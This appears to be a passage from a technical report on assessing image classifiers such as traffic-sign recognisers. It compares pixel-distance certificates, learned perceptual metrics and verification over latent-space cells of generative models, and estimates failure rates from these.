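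Within a radius of 0.4, a white stroke can fade to a brightness of 0.6, and a new stroke can appear on the black background at a brightness of 0.4, which is enough to close the gaps in a 3 and make it resemble an 8. At a radius of 0.5, the ball around every digit includes the same uniform grey image.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a classifier with a published proof that, for 87% of MNIST test digits, it gives the original label everywhere within an L-infinity distance of 0.4. On the program's 100 pictures at that radius, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-altered digits, it agreed with them on 12%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. The proof is mathematically correct, but it is a mistake to assume that the original label is still the right one throughout the ball.

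The figures at 0.3 are less certain than they appear in the table. Jacobsen and colleagues describe what seems to be the same experiment with the program at that radius. Their table also gives 21%, but they report in the text that people agreed on a new label for only 14 of the 100 digits. The 21% may include every digit for which a new label was merely the most common answer. Even 14% is enough to show that a ball of radius 0.3 can contain images with different correct labels. Dong and colleagues' MNIST cells are exactly this size if their 0.3 is half the side of a cell.

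The experiment doesn't show how much these pictures add to a failure rate, because that depends on how often they occur in operation. The program and the editor searched for them, whereas random noise would almost never produce a new stroke. If 1 in 1,000 operational pictures in a cell shows a different digit from the centre, a classifier that never changes its label there fails on 1 in 1,000, but an assessor relying on the proof would record a failure rate of zero. That error is as large as the failure rate Siemens suggested as a limit for safety-related uses.

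### Why no radius avoids both errors

Tramèr and colleagues say a distance is aligned with the true labels if every picture is closer to all pictures with its own label than to any picture with another label. L2 is misaligned because the 7 above is closer to the original 1 than the shifted 1 is.

ε* is the distance from a picture to the nearest one with a different label. If pixel distance is misaligned at that picture, some other picture with the same label is further away than ε*. A ball around the first picture with a radius below ε* leaves out this same-label picture, so a classifier proved robust on the ball may still mislabel it. If the radius is above ε*, the ball includes a picture with a different label, and a classifier that is robust on the whole ball must mislabel that picture.

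In the example, ε* is at most 3.5. An L2 ball of radius 3 leaves out the shifted 1. A ball of radius 5 also leaves it out and wrongly includes the 7. A ball of radius 7 includes both.

If the radius is below ε*, the assessor only lacks evidence about the pictures outside the ball, which the classifier may still get right. But a classifier that is robust throughout a ball with a radius above ε* must make a mistake. So the assessor should keep the radius below ε* and look for other evidence about the pictures left out.

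Training for robustness can also make a classifier perform worse outside the ball. Tramèr and colleagues found that even classifiers trained for L-infinity radii below 0.1 matched people's labels for the altered digits less often than an ordinary classifier did.

We should not expect to find a perfectly aligned distance, since Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task itself. With such a distance, we could classify every picture by its nearest example, using only one labelled example per class. A cell needs much less, because its distance only has to keep other labels out of a small region around the centre.

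### Why separated data do not settle the question

The results at 0.3 seem to conflict with measurements of real data sets. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) call r-separation empirically well motivated. They cite Yang and colleagues (2020), who measured how far apart differently labelled images are in standard data sets. Dong and colleagues' values of r imply L-infinity gaps of about 0.74 in MNIST and 0.21 in CIFAR-10.

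For MNIST, r is 0.369, so r-separation does not guarantee that a ball of radius 0.4 has a single label. Under r-separation, a ball of radius 0.3 should have only one label, but people saw new digits inside balls of that size.

Both findings can be true because they concern different images. Yang and colleagues measured distances between images in the data. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large version of MNIST might not contain their altered digits.

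Labels can change within half the gap between data points, even when the gap is large. Fading one digit into the nearest digit of another class, 0.74 away, produces a series of pictures. If people give each picture one of the two labels, the label must change somewhere along the way, at a point within 0.37 of at least one of the two digits and possibly much closer. For that digit, r is an upper limit on the safe radius, but the assessor needs a lower limit.

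Mangal and colleagues show that if an adversary can change each input by a distance of at most ε, a classifier's accuracy cannot fall below the share of inputs on which it is both correct and provably robust within ε. Their theorem assumes r-separation with r equal to ε, and also that the true label stays the same within ε of every input. They say that the separation makes the second assumption feasible. But separation doesn't guarantee it, and the MNIST study is evidence against the assumption at a distance of 0.3.

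If the network received only pictures like those in the data set during operation, the measured gaps would be the right ones to use. The delivery vehicle's maker can't assume this, because faded paint, dirt and graffiti put grey strokes on real signs, much as the image editor did on digits.

### Learned perceptual distances

One alternative is to replace pixel distance with a distance learned from people's judgements. The best known is LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. It runs both pictures through a trained image network, which produces a list of numbers at each position in each layer. LPIPS scales every list to length 1 and compares the lists from the two pictures:

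d² = Σ (1/HₗWₗ) Σ ‖wₗ ⊙ (gₗ(x) − gₗ(y))‖².

Here gₗ(x) is the scaled list at one position of layer l for picture x, and Hₗ and Wₗ are the layer's height and width. The inner sum runs over positions and the outer sum over layers. The weights wₗ, learned from human judgements of similarity, multiply the entries one by one.

DreamSim (2023) combines the outputs of three larger networks into one list of numbers per picture. The distance between two pictures is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. Its developers tuned it on sets of three pictures, a reference and two variations, where people had chosen the variation that looked more like the reference. DreamSim makes the same choice as people about 96% of the time.

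These distances can bring pictures that show the same thing closer together. *MS-GS* (2025), a paper on reconstructing scenes from photographs, reports that shifting a picture by a few pixels hardly changed its DreamSim score but steeply lowered its scores on two older measures, PSNR and SSIM. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) found that DreamSim changed gradually with severity for 10 of 12 kinds of image corruption. LPIPS changed sharply after a little blurring and then hardly at all, so an LPIPS ball would not separate light blur from heavy blur well.

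LPIPS and comparisons of network features are less helpful for pictures that look alike but need different labels. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) points out that LPIPS measures how similar two pictures look, which may not match what matters for a task, and that comparing network features can miss details the task depends on. For example, speed signs for 30 and 80 differ by part of one digit, but a driver needs to tell them apart.

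### Attacks on perceptual distances and certificates for them

Learned distances share the weaknesses of the networks that compute them. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, searched for changes of at most 0.05 per pixel value that increased the LPIPS distance most. People could hardly see the changes, but for nearly every picture the distance rose above 0.5, the level at which earlier work found differences visible. Training the distance on attacked pictures made it more stable but gave no formal guarantee.

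DreamSim is vulnerable too. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) attacked the reference pictures in DreamSim's three-picture test. DreamSim's agreement with people fell from 96% to 46% under attacks of L2 size 0.5, and to under 1% at size 2.0.

An assessor who only samples pictures from operation may rarely meet such cases, because somebody has to search for them. But a proof about a perceptual ball has to hold for them, since it covers every picture in the ball. The attacks also show that a small perceptual ball can leave out pictures that look identical to its centre.

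LipSim is a distance built to resist these attacks. Its network is 1-Lipschitz, so its output never moves further than its input does. With outputs of length 1, this guarantees that changing one of two pictures by an L2 amount δ changes the distance between them by at most δ. For the three-picture test, Ghazanfari and colleagues can also calculate a radius within which no change to the reference picture reverses the choice.

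The LipSim version with the best certified result at the smallest radius matches human judgments on 83% of the sets. The match is provably stable within an L2 radius of 0.14 on 66% of the sets, and within 0.42 on 23%. Brightening a 224 by 224 photograph by one level moves it a distance of 1.5, which is beyond both radii. The certificate shows that the LipSim distance is stable in a small pixel ball, but not that it matches human perception elsewhere or that any sign classifier is correct on a LipSim ball.

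Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, certify a classifier directly in LPIPS distance. Their classifier stores several prototypes per class as points in a network's feature space and gives an image the label of the nearest prototype. Suppose the nearest prototype of the correct class is at distance a and the nearest of any other class is at distance b. Moving the image an LPIPS distance t can increase a by at most t and reduce b by at most t, so the label cannot change while t is less than (b − a)/2. They then use known limits on the features to enlarge this certified radius.

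On CIFAR-10, the classifier labelled 80.3% of test pictures correctly, and Voráček and Hein certified 40.5% at the LPIPS radius they used for comparison with earlier work. But pixel attacks reduced its accuracy to 23% at an L-infinity radius of 2/255 and to zero at 8/255. This is consistent with the attacks on LPIPS, where tiny pixel changes produced large perceptual distances. As with randomized smoothing, the certificate doesn't cover the vehicle's original network.

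*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) builds distances from versions of CLIP, a network trained on pictures and text, that have been trained to resist attack. It reports that these distances are more robust than earlier ones, but it relies on that training, whereas LipSim restricts the network so that robustness can be proved.

### The case for norm balls

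Mangal and colleagues know that norm balls are a poor match for what people see, but argue that robustness in them is a minimal requirement for using a network where security matters. This is convincing for small radii, because if a change that nobody can see alters the label, the classifier has made a mistake that an attacker could exploit.

The argument is weaker for a failure rate. A mistake on a picture that never occurs in operation adds nothing to the rate, so a classifier can fail the robustness test in many balls and still be reliable in ordinary use. At large radii, robustness isn't a requirement. A classifier that agreed with people on every picture would fail the robustness test for 88% of the hand-altered digits at a radius of 0.4. Mangal and colleagues accept the principle, saying it would be unreasonable to expect the same output after an image's meaning visibly changes.

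They also argue that other kinds of robustness build on norm balls, which is true of the methods. To verify robustness to rotation, for example, researchers can limit the angle instead of the pixels and use much of the same mathematics. Voráček and Hein's certificate covers an L2 ball in a space of features, and LipSim's covers an L2 ball of pixels.

A proof for an L-infinity ball of radius 0.3 gives no guarantee about a sharp-edged digit moved by one pixel. Mangal and colleagues cite studies in which training for norm balls also improved other kinds of robustness, but an assessor would have to measure any such benefit for the classifier being assessed. Conversely, Voráček and Hein's classifier had strong guarantees in LPIPS distance but almost no resistance to small pixel changes.

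Their remaining argument is that nobody can formally specify semantic similarity in general. The result that an aligned distance is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier supports this. They also argue that any certificate relying on a second network to judge similarity is unsound, because an attacker could fool both networks at once. That claim is too strong, because LPIPS is a fixed formula once its network is fixed, and Voráček and Hein prove exact statements about it. Nobody can prove that a small LPIPS distance means two images show the same content, but the same is true of a pixel distance. An assessor also rarely needs similarity in general, and can exactly describe specific changes such as a range of brightness or a rotation of up to 5 degrees.

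### Checks on a data set

An assessor can test a distance on the pictures at hand before building cells with it.

1. Measure what the cells leave out. Collect pairs of pictures that certainly show the same thing, such as neighbouring video frames of one sign, or the same sign before and after a cloud passes. Then count how many pairs are closer together than the cell's radius. If only 2 in 100 are, a proof about the cell covers very little of the variation that the camera meets. Shifting pictures by one pixel and brightening them by 0.1 gives a quick first version of this test.

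2. Look for different labels beyond the data. Before measuring the smallest distance between differently labelled pictures, the assessor should shift, rotate and resize the pictures from other classes, as Tramèr and colleagues did. If this gives a smaller distance than the unaltered pictures do, the original estimate of r was too large.

3. Ask people to label pictures from the edge of the cells. Move 100 pictures as far as the radius allows towards a close match from another class, mix them with unaltered ones, and have several people label them all. If no label changes, the assessor can be 95% confident that this search would find a change in fewer than 3% of cells. A person with an image editor should try as well, because at 0.4 the hand-altered digits changed label more than twice as often as the program's. If labels do change, the radius has to shrink, and the assessor should then repeat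 the first check.

4. Compare several distances on the same labels. Draw a picture at random, another with the same label and a third with a different one, and count how often the first two are closer together. A useless distance scores about 50%. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) describes a similar test with 10,000 random pairs of each kind. It checked whether two crops of one texture came out closer than a crop and a generated imitation, and DreamSim was the most consistent of the three distances tested. For cells, the assessor should repeat the count using the nearest differently labelled picture each time, because that is the one most likely to end up inside the ball.

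## Verifying a classifier over cells in a generative model's latent space

A small pixel ball around a picture of a sign leaves out the same picture with the sign moved one pixel to the side, but a generator can often make both pictures from nearly the same latent code. A latent cell is a range of these codes, so an assessor can ask whether the classifier is correct on every picture the generator makes from that range.

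Running a generator g and then a classifier f gives a single network, f(g(z)), whose input is the code z. A verifier can bound this network's output over a box of codes as it would over a box of pixels. The box of codes has far fewer dimensions. In three of the main studies, 4 or 8 numbers vary, while the pictures have between 128 and 5,120 values. The proof covers only pictures that the generator can make, so the assessor needs separate evidence that these match what the camera records.

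The work has six steps.

1. Train the generator. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator learns to fool a second network that tries to tell generated pictures from real ones. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is an autoencoder that turns each picture into a range of likely codes instead of a single one. A conditional generator also takes known information as input, such as the type of sign.

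2. Divide the latent space, usually into a grid of boxes, and leave out regions where the generator makes unrecognisable pictures.

3. Assign the required output to each cell. If a conditional generator has "stop" as its input, the required label is "stop". Otherwise someone has to look at pictures from the cell.

4. Propagate bounds through both networks. If the lower bound on the margin is positive, the failure rate on the cell's generated pictures is zero.

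5. Split the cells that fail. The assessor halves the box along one of its dimensions and tries each half again, because smaller boxes give tighter bounds.

6. Inspect the counterexamples. Each one is a code, so the assessor can generate its picture and look at it. A clear stop sign with the label "park" is a mistake by the classifier. A grey smear means that the generator needs more training data in that region.

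### Keeping track of the dependence between pixels

Suppose a generator maps a number z between 0 and 1 to a two-pixel picture, g(z) = (z, 1 − z), so the second pixel gets darker as the first gets brighter. For a picture with pixel values x₁ and x₂, the classifier's margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, and its label is correct when the margin is positive.

Each pixel can take any value from 0 to 1, so the smallest pixel box around all the generated pictures is the unit square. The margin over this box ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, and the verifier correctly rejects the box because the black picture (0, 0) has a margin of −0.5. But the generator never makes that picture. The two pixels it generates always add up to 1, so the joined function is z + (1 − z) − 0.5 = 0.5 for every code.

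To get this answer from the joined networks, the verifier has to keep each pixel as an expression in z, so that z and −z cancel when the classifier adds the pixels. If it calculates a range for each pixel and passes only those ranges to the classifier, it is checking the whole square again and gets a lower bound of −0.5. Linear bound propagation keeps the expressions exactly in this example, though in larger networks its errors usually grow from layer to layer.

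Splitting the cell can make up for lost dependence. If we cut the range of z into n equal pieces, each pixel varies by 1/n within a piece, and the pixel ranges alone give a margin of at least 0.5 − 1/n, so three pieces are enough for a proof. But if a code has eight numbers and each needs three pieces, the assessor must check 6,561 boxes.

### Cells over position and heading

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) applies the construction to a network that steers a small aircraft along a runway. The paper cites earlier work that verified a face classifier along line segments in a latent space. The 2021 study covers whole regions instead of line segments and follows the aircraft over time.

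The network receives a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels from a camera on the wing. It estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle, and a fixed rule turns these estimates into a steering angle. The generator is a conditional GAN with four inputs: the position, the heading and two latent numbers for other variation, such as which part of the dashed centre line is in view. Katz and colleagues trained it on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. Most verification tools at the time could only handle plain ReLU layers, so they trained a simpler network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to imitate the original generator.

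They divided the ranges of position and heading into 128 parts each, giving 16,384 cells, and did not divide the ranges of the two latent variables. For each cell, the verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angles that any position, heading and latent code in it could produce. They then used the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could reach at the next step.

The proofs show that the aircraft, starting anywhere on the runway, stays on it if its heading error is reasonably small. If the heading is within 10 degrees of the runway's direction, the aircraft reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and remains there. Katz and colleagues map the proved cells but do not report what share of all cells they make up or how long the computation took. In the inconclusive cells on the runway, the aircraft is near the edge and pointing outwards, and probably has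 no time to turn.

The generator often made faulty pictures from codes near the edge of the latent range, so Katz and colleagues cut the range of each latent number from ±1 to ±0.8. They found that the smaller range reproduced the training pictures almost as well as the full one. Training draws the two latent numbers uniformly from the full range, so the smaller square holds only 64% of the codes. An assessor who used the generator's distribution as the operational profile would have to put the other 36% in a remainder cell. It would be better to weight the cells by the codes that best reproduce operational pictures.

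These proofs also lose some of the dependence between variables. Suppose the heading error is between 0 and 1 degree and the controller removes half of it at each step. The new error is then between 0 and 0.5. But if the verifier bounds the error between 0 and 1 and the correction separately between 0 and 0.5, subtracting them gives a range from −0.5 to 1, three times as wide.

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, avoid much of this loss by joining the equations of motion to the two networks and by joining several time steps before rounding the result to whole cells. On the taxiing problem, the older method's final set of reachable states was 175% larger than theirs. They also tested an emergency braking system with convolutional and transformer layers and 24 times as many image values. The older method could not prove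 any state safe there, but the new one made a safety analysis possible.

A sign classifier labels one picture at a time, so assessing it requires no equations of motion, only the range of its outputs in each cell.

### Cells around a labelled picture

Most datasets of sign images include labels but not the camera's position. An assessor can still use a generator that makes altered versions of a labelled image, because the required label for each version is the original's label.

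In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) trained conditional VAEs of this kind, one for each type of change, such as blur, fog or rotation. The code has eight numbers, each measured in standard deviations from its mean for that picture. A cell contains every code whose size is at most δ.

Many image generators end in sigmoid units, which use the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) to keep each pixel value between 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues' generators have one for every pixel value. Verifiers built for functions made of straight-line pieces can only enclose the sigmoid's curve between lines. For example, if a unit's input lies between −2 and 2, two lines with a slope of 0.105 through the ends of the curve enclose it. At an input of 0, the lines allow any output from 0.33 to 0.67, although the true output is 0.5. The verifier may then report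 a counterexample that the generator cannot produce, in which this pixel is 0.6.

Wu and colleagues compare each counterexample with the true curve. If a point lies off the curve, they add a bound made of two straight segments that meet on the curve and cut off the false point, then run the verifier again. The first round adds at most 30 bounds, and the limit doubles each round. Adding bounds for every pixel at the start led to smaller proved cells.

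In one set-up with sheared digits, refinement raised the average δ that the verifier could prove from 0.139 to 0.157, and the average time from 8 to 84 seconds. The larger cell is only 13% wider, but it has about 2.6 times the volume because it has eight dimensions.

They then took 100 correctly classified pictures for each change and counted how many cells the verifier could prove within 20 minutes each:

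| Data set | Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST | Contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST | Blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST | Scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST | Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

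Average times ranged from 3 seconds to just over 4 minutes. The classifiers were very small, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units for MNIST. The verifier may simply have run out of time on some of the cells it did not prove, so the single proof for rotation at δ = 0.5 does not mean that the classifier fails on 99% of rotated digits.

Even the largest of these cells contains only a small fraction of the changed versions of a picture that the generator can produce. The paper does not specify whether δ limits each of the eight numbers in the code or the code's overall length. Assuming that the codes follow the VAE's normal distribution, a cell with δ = 0.5 holds about 1 in 2,200 of these versions if δ limits each number, and about 1 in 110,000 if it limits the length. To hold 95% of the versions, a cell would have to let every number vary by 2.7 in each direction.

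The share of proved cells is also a poor guide to the failure rate. Wu and colleagues compared two training methods whose classifiers labelled 78.7% and 79.5% of generated sheared digits correctly. At δ = 0.1, the verifier proved 37% of the cells for the first and 74% for the second. They see this as a reason to verify classifiers as well as test them. But the sampled figures give a better estimate of the failure rate, at least when failures are common enough to appear in a sample.

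### Cells drawn around groups of codes

An assessor can also derive the shape of the cells from the data. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) does this for two networks that steer a simulated car. Its method, SEVIN, uses a VAE to compress 80-by-64 greyscale images into codes of 8 numbers.

They group the pictures by steering command and draw a convex shape around each group's codes, leaving out codes far from the group's mean, then enlarge the shape slightly. The controller has to keep its steering within the group's range everywhere in the shape. The five cells are for commands below 0, above 0, from −0.4 to −0.1, from −0.1 to 0.1, and from 0.1 to 0.4.

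α,β-CROWN verified all five cells for both controllers on unaltered pictures, taking less than a second for each. Parameshwaran and Wang then changed the brightness of the pictures or added vertical motion blur. For each level of change, they trained a new VAE on both the original and altered pictures and redrew the cells.

| Change | Level | NvidiaNet: cells proved | ResNet18: cells proved |
|---|---|---|---|
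| Brightness | 80–120% | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Brightness | 60–140% | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Brightness | 50–150% | Not reported | 3 of 5 |
| Motion blur | 1–2 pixels | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Motion blur | 3–4 pixels | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Motion blur | 5–6 pixels | Not reported | 5 of 5 |

All of NvidiaNet's failures were in the cell for commands from 0.1 to 0.4. ResNet18 failed there too at the widest brightness range, and in the cell for all commands above 0. (The paper's discussion describes more failures under blur than its table of results, which the counts here follow.)

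Parameshwaran and Wang also verified the controllers using limits on each pixel, which took 3 to 5 seconds per property, up to about ten times as long as SEVIN. But the two methods cover different sets of pictures, so these times do not show that SEVIN gives the same guarantee faster.

The required outputs are less certain than the proofs. The paper argues that any code inside the shape gives a picture that needs a command from the group's range, because the code is a mixture of the group's codes. This is circular, because it assumes that mixing codes keeps the required command within that range. If a group's codes form a horseshoe, the convex shape also fills the gap in the middle, where pictures that need a different command may lie. An assessor can check for this by encoding pictures from the other groups and counting how many of their codes fall inside the shape.

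The cells also leave out many pictures. The formula for dropping distant codes keeps only those within two standard deviations of the group's mean. If a group's codes followed a normal distribution with the same spread in all eight directions, only 14% would be that close. There are probably also gaps between neighbouring cells. If the cells for −0.1 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.4 overlapped, a controller that passed both tests would have to steer at exactly 0.1 throughout the overlap. Pictures whose correct command is near 0.1 may therefore lie in neither cell.

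### Proofs that skip the generator

*Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment Under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents AuditAI, a method that leaves the generator out of the proof. An encoder turns each picture into a code, which goes both to the generator and to the layers that choose the label, so the verifier has to bound only the layers between the code and the label.

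Their reason is the same as in the two-pixel example. A box around the generated pictures is much larger than the set of pictures, so a verifier that goes through pixel space may be able to verify only a tiny range of codes. A proof that covers only a 1-degree turn of a face, for instance, would have little practical use.

AuditAI also trains the classifier to be easy to verify. The training aims for correct labels, a good worst-case margin over a range of latent codes, and good generated pictures. On ImageNet, the resulting classifier tolerated changes 25% larger in L2 distance than a classifier trained for pixel bounds, at the same verified accuracy of 88%. The gain was 22% for chest X-rays, 19% for pictures of towers and 24% for faces.

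The advantage of this design over the joined network is that its proofs apply to real pictures. The classifier's label depends only on the code, so any camera picture whose code falls in a proved box will get the proved label. That label is still wrong if the encoder puts a picture of a different sign in the box. An assessor can estimate how often this happens by encoding labelled pictures from operation. The maker must build the classifier around the shared code, so this design cannot help with the delivery vehicle's finished network.

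AuditAI's rule for using the classifier includes codes that its proofs don't cover. Each proof varies one number of the code by ε around one training picture and keeps the other numbers fixed. Bharadhwaj and colleagues suggest combining these ranges into one, for example from the mean of the lower limits minus one standard deviation to the mean of the upper limits plus one standard deviation. Suppose two training pictures have the values 0 and 1, and ε is 0.1. The proofs cover −0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9 to 1.1, but the combined range is −0.1 to 1.1, and two thirds of it has no proof. An assessor should treat a code as verified only if a proof covers it.

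### The cost of more dimensions and longer generators

The number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If Katz and colleagues had also divided their two latent numbers into 128 parts each, they would have needed 268 million cells instead of 16,384. Covering 95% of the changed versions of one picture with cells as wide as Wu and colleagues' largest would take about six cells along each of the eight dimensions, or 1.7 million in total. Wu and colleagues averaged 13.7 seconds per cell for changes in a digit's brightness, and at that rate verifying all the cells would take 266 days.

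An assessor can reduce the number of cells by splitting only those that fail, and only along the dimensions that matter. Using fewer dimensions reduces it much more. Brightness, for example, is a single quantity, and a generator with one input for it would need about six cells per picture.

Recent work suggests that proofs quickly become scarce as codes get longer. In *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise*, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) studied a radio system that sends a short code instead of a whole picture, which the receiver then decodes and classifies. They ran verifiers on the encoder, decoder and classifier together, against noise that an attacker adds to the code, and proved 263 of 600 properties. They proved about half of the properties when the code had 16 numbers and almost none when it had 64. Some of the unproved properties were false,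 because attacks succeeded against them. The noise has little to do with weather or viewing angle, so these figures do not indicate how reliable a classifier would be in ordinary use.

In all of these methods except AuditAI, the generator adds layers to the network being verified, and the verifier has to bound every one of them before it reaches the classifier.

Diffusion models would add far more layers. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time, running a large network at every step. With 50 steps and a 20-layer network, the verifier would have to analyze 1,000 layers before reaching the classifier. The code is also much longer, because it is the starting noise, which usually has as many numbers as the picture or a compressed version of it. When the code has as many numbers as the picture, a grid of latent cells is as impractical as a grid of pixel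 cells.

An assessor can still sample pictures from a diffusion model and use them to estimate the classifier's failure rate. The assessor can also train a small generator to imitate the diffusion model, as Katz and colleagues did with their GAN, and verify the classifier on the small generator's pictures.

Having many cells does not make the weights harder to estimate, because proved cells add nothing to the failure rate and the assessor needs only their combined probability. Suppose the vehicle's maker encodes 10,000 independent operational pictures, and 9,800 of the codes fall in proved cells. If people label only the other 200 pictures and find 10 errors, the estimated failure rate is 0.1%. But the 9,800 are camera pictures, and the proofs cover only the pictures that the generator makes from their codes.

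## Checking the generator and the latent distance

A camera picture whose code falls in a proved cell can still get the wrong label, because it is never exactly the picture that the generator makes from that code. A generator with 8 inputs can only reach an 8-dimensional surface in pixel space. For pictures of 196,608 values, this surface has zero volume, and sensor noise alone can push a real picture off it. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) point out in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* that such a guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that its camera model is faithful.

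### From generated pictures to real ones

An assessor can extend a proof to camera pictures that lie close to the surface. Take a cell C of latent codes with the required label "stop", and suppose that three conditions hold:

1. Every camera picture in the cell lies within a distance d of g(z) for some code z in C.
2. The classifier outputs "stop" on every picture within d of g(z), for every z in C.
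3. The correct label of every camera picture in the cell is "stop".

By the first condition, the camera picture is near a generated one. By the second, the classifier's output is constant near that generated picture, and by the third, that output is correct. The failure rate on the cell's real pictures is therefore zero.

In the two-pixel example, the generator makes pictures (z, 1 − z) and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which equals 0.5 for every such picture. Changing each pixel by at most d lowers the margin by at most 2d, so the classifier is stable for any d below 0.25. A camera picture (0.35, 0.55) is 0.05 from the generated picture (0.4, 0.6) in L-infinity distance, so the proof covers it. The proof does not cover the black picture (0, 0), which is 0.5 from the nearest generated picture.

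To check the second condition, a verifier can bound f(g(z) + δ) over all codes in the cell and all pixel changes δ of size up to d. But δ has as many dimensions as the picture, so this brings back the high dimensionality that working in the latent space had removed. Katz and colleagues left this combination of generated variation and pixel noise to future work.

The third condition needs separate evidence. People saw different digits in MNIST pictures within 0.3 of the originals, and a camera picture near a generated stop sign could also show something other than a stop sign.

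### Measuring the distance on held-out pictures

The simplest way to measure d is to encode a camera picture, decode the result and take the pixel distance between the original and decoded pictures. This reconstruction error is an upper limit on the distance to the surface, because another code may give a closer picture. Wong and Kolter (2020) get a tighter limit in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* by searching for the best code with gradient descent. The search has to stay inside the cell, since a close match from a neighbouring cell does not satisfy the first condition.

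Katz and colleagues instead used a verification tool to find, for each of their 10,000 training pictures, the closest picture that the generator can make at the same position and heading. They plotted the share of training pictures whose closest match was within each distance, and called this share recall. The plot helped them choose between generators, but distances measured on training pictures are probably smaller than those on new pictures.

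For a statistical bound, the assessor needs n independent operational pictures that were not used in training. If d is the largest of their distances, a conformal bound gives a probability of at most 1/(n + 1) that the next picture lies further away, averaged over the samples the assessor might have drawn. The stronger form used earlier for sampling norm balls also applies, so with 3,000 pictures the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 operational pictures lie beyond d. The assessor can assume that the classifier fails on all of those and add 0.001 to the failure rate. None of these measurements requires labels.

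A bound that holds for most of the whole stream of pictures can still fail often within one cell. If 1% of all pictures lie beyond d and night pictures make up 5% of the total, up to a fifth of the night pictures could lie beyond it. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) addresses a similar problem in perception networks, whose errors vary with the state of the vehicle. The method divides the states into regions and gives each its own conformal bound, which makes the overall analysis less conservative. Doing the same for latent cells requires enough held-out pictures in every region.

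*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds, at a stated confidence, the gap between a simulator's behaviour and the real system's in every state, including states that nobody sampled. The user must supply a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how quickly behaviour can change from one state to the next. An assessor would find such a limit hard to justify for camera images, because a small movement can bring a sign out of shadow.

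### Why the distance usually exceeds the proved radius

Wong and Kolter trained a generator to reproduce common corruptions of CIFAR-10 pictures, such as blur and fog. They report an average approximation error of 0.005 when the code has to stay within a limited range, and a reconstruction error of 0.001. If these are mean squared errors on pixel values from 0 to 1, they correspond to L2 distances of 3.9 and 1.8. The largest change in any one value is then at least 0.07 for the first and 0.03 for the second. (Their figure for rotated, shifted and skewed MNIST digits, 0.11, is probably on another scale, because a completely black picture is only about that far from a typical digit.)

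The radii that classifiers can tolerate are smaller. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) trains CIFAR-10 classifiers to resist L-infinity changes of 8/255, or 0.031. That radius is used for training and attack, and a provable radius may be smaller still. Randomized smoothing with noise of 0.5 gave an L2 radius of at most 1.9. The approximation error of 3.9 is about twice that, and it is only an average, while the transfer argument needs a d that covers nearly every picture.

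Better training reduces the error, but only down to the level of the camera's noise. Suppose a generator reproduces a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels perfectly except for sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255. The L2 distance between the photograph and the generator's output would still be 0.01 × √150,528 = 3.9, while the certified radius in the ImageNet results is 0.5. The L-infinity distance, which is the largest of the 150,528 errors, would typically be about 0.046. Choosing a better latent code hardly helps, because a code of 8 numbers can fit the noise in only 8 of its 150,528 dimensions.

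Wong and Kolter prove that a well-trained conditional VAE has a code for each altered picture that reproduces it with a squared error of at most E/(1 − α). Here E is the average squared reconstruction error and α is a small number such as 0.05. But the code may lie anywhere in a ball whose radius grows with another part of the training loss, which measures how far the encoder's codes differ from the generator's standard distribution. For the CIFAR-10 model, the reported loss gives a radius of more than 11 standard deviations, whereas the largest cells that Wu and colleagues verified, with different generators, had a δ of 0.5.

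### Comparing outputs instead of pixels

Most sensor noise has little effect on a good classifier, so an assessor can measure how much the output changes instead. Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) do this in *Bridging Dimensions* for networks that steer from images. They verify simpler controllers with few inputs, use conformal prediction to bound the difference between these and the image controller, and enlarge the verified result by that bound.

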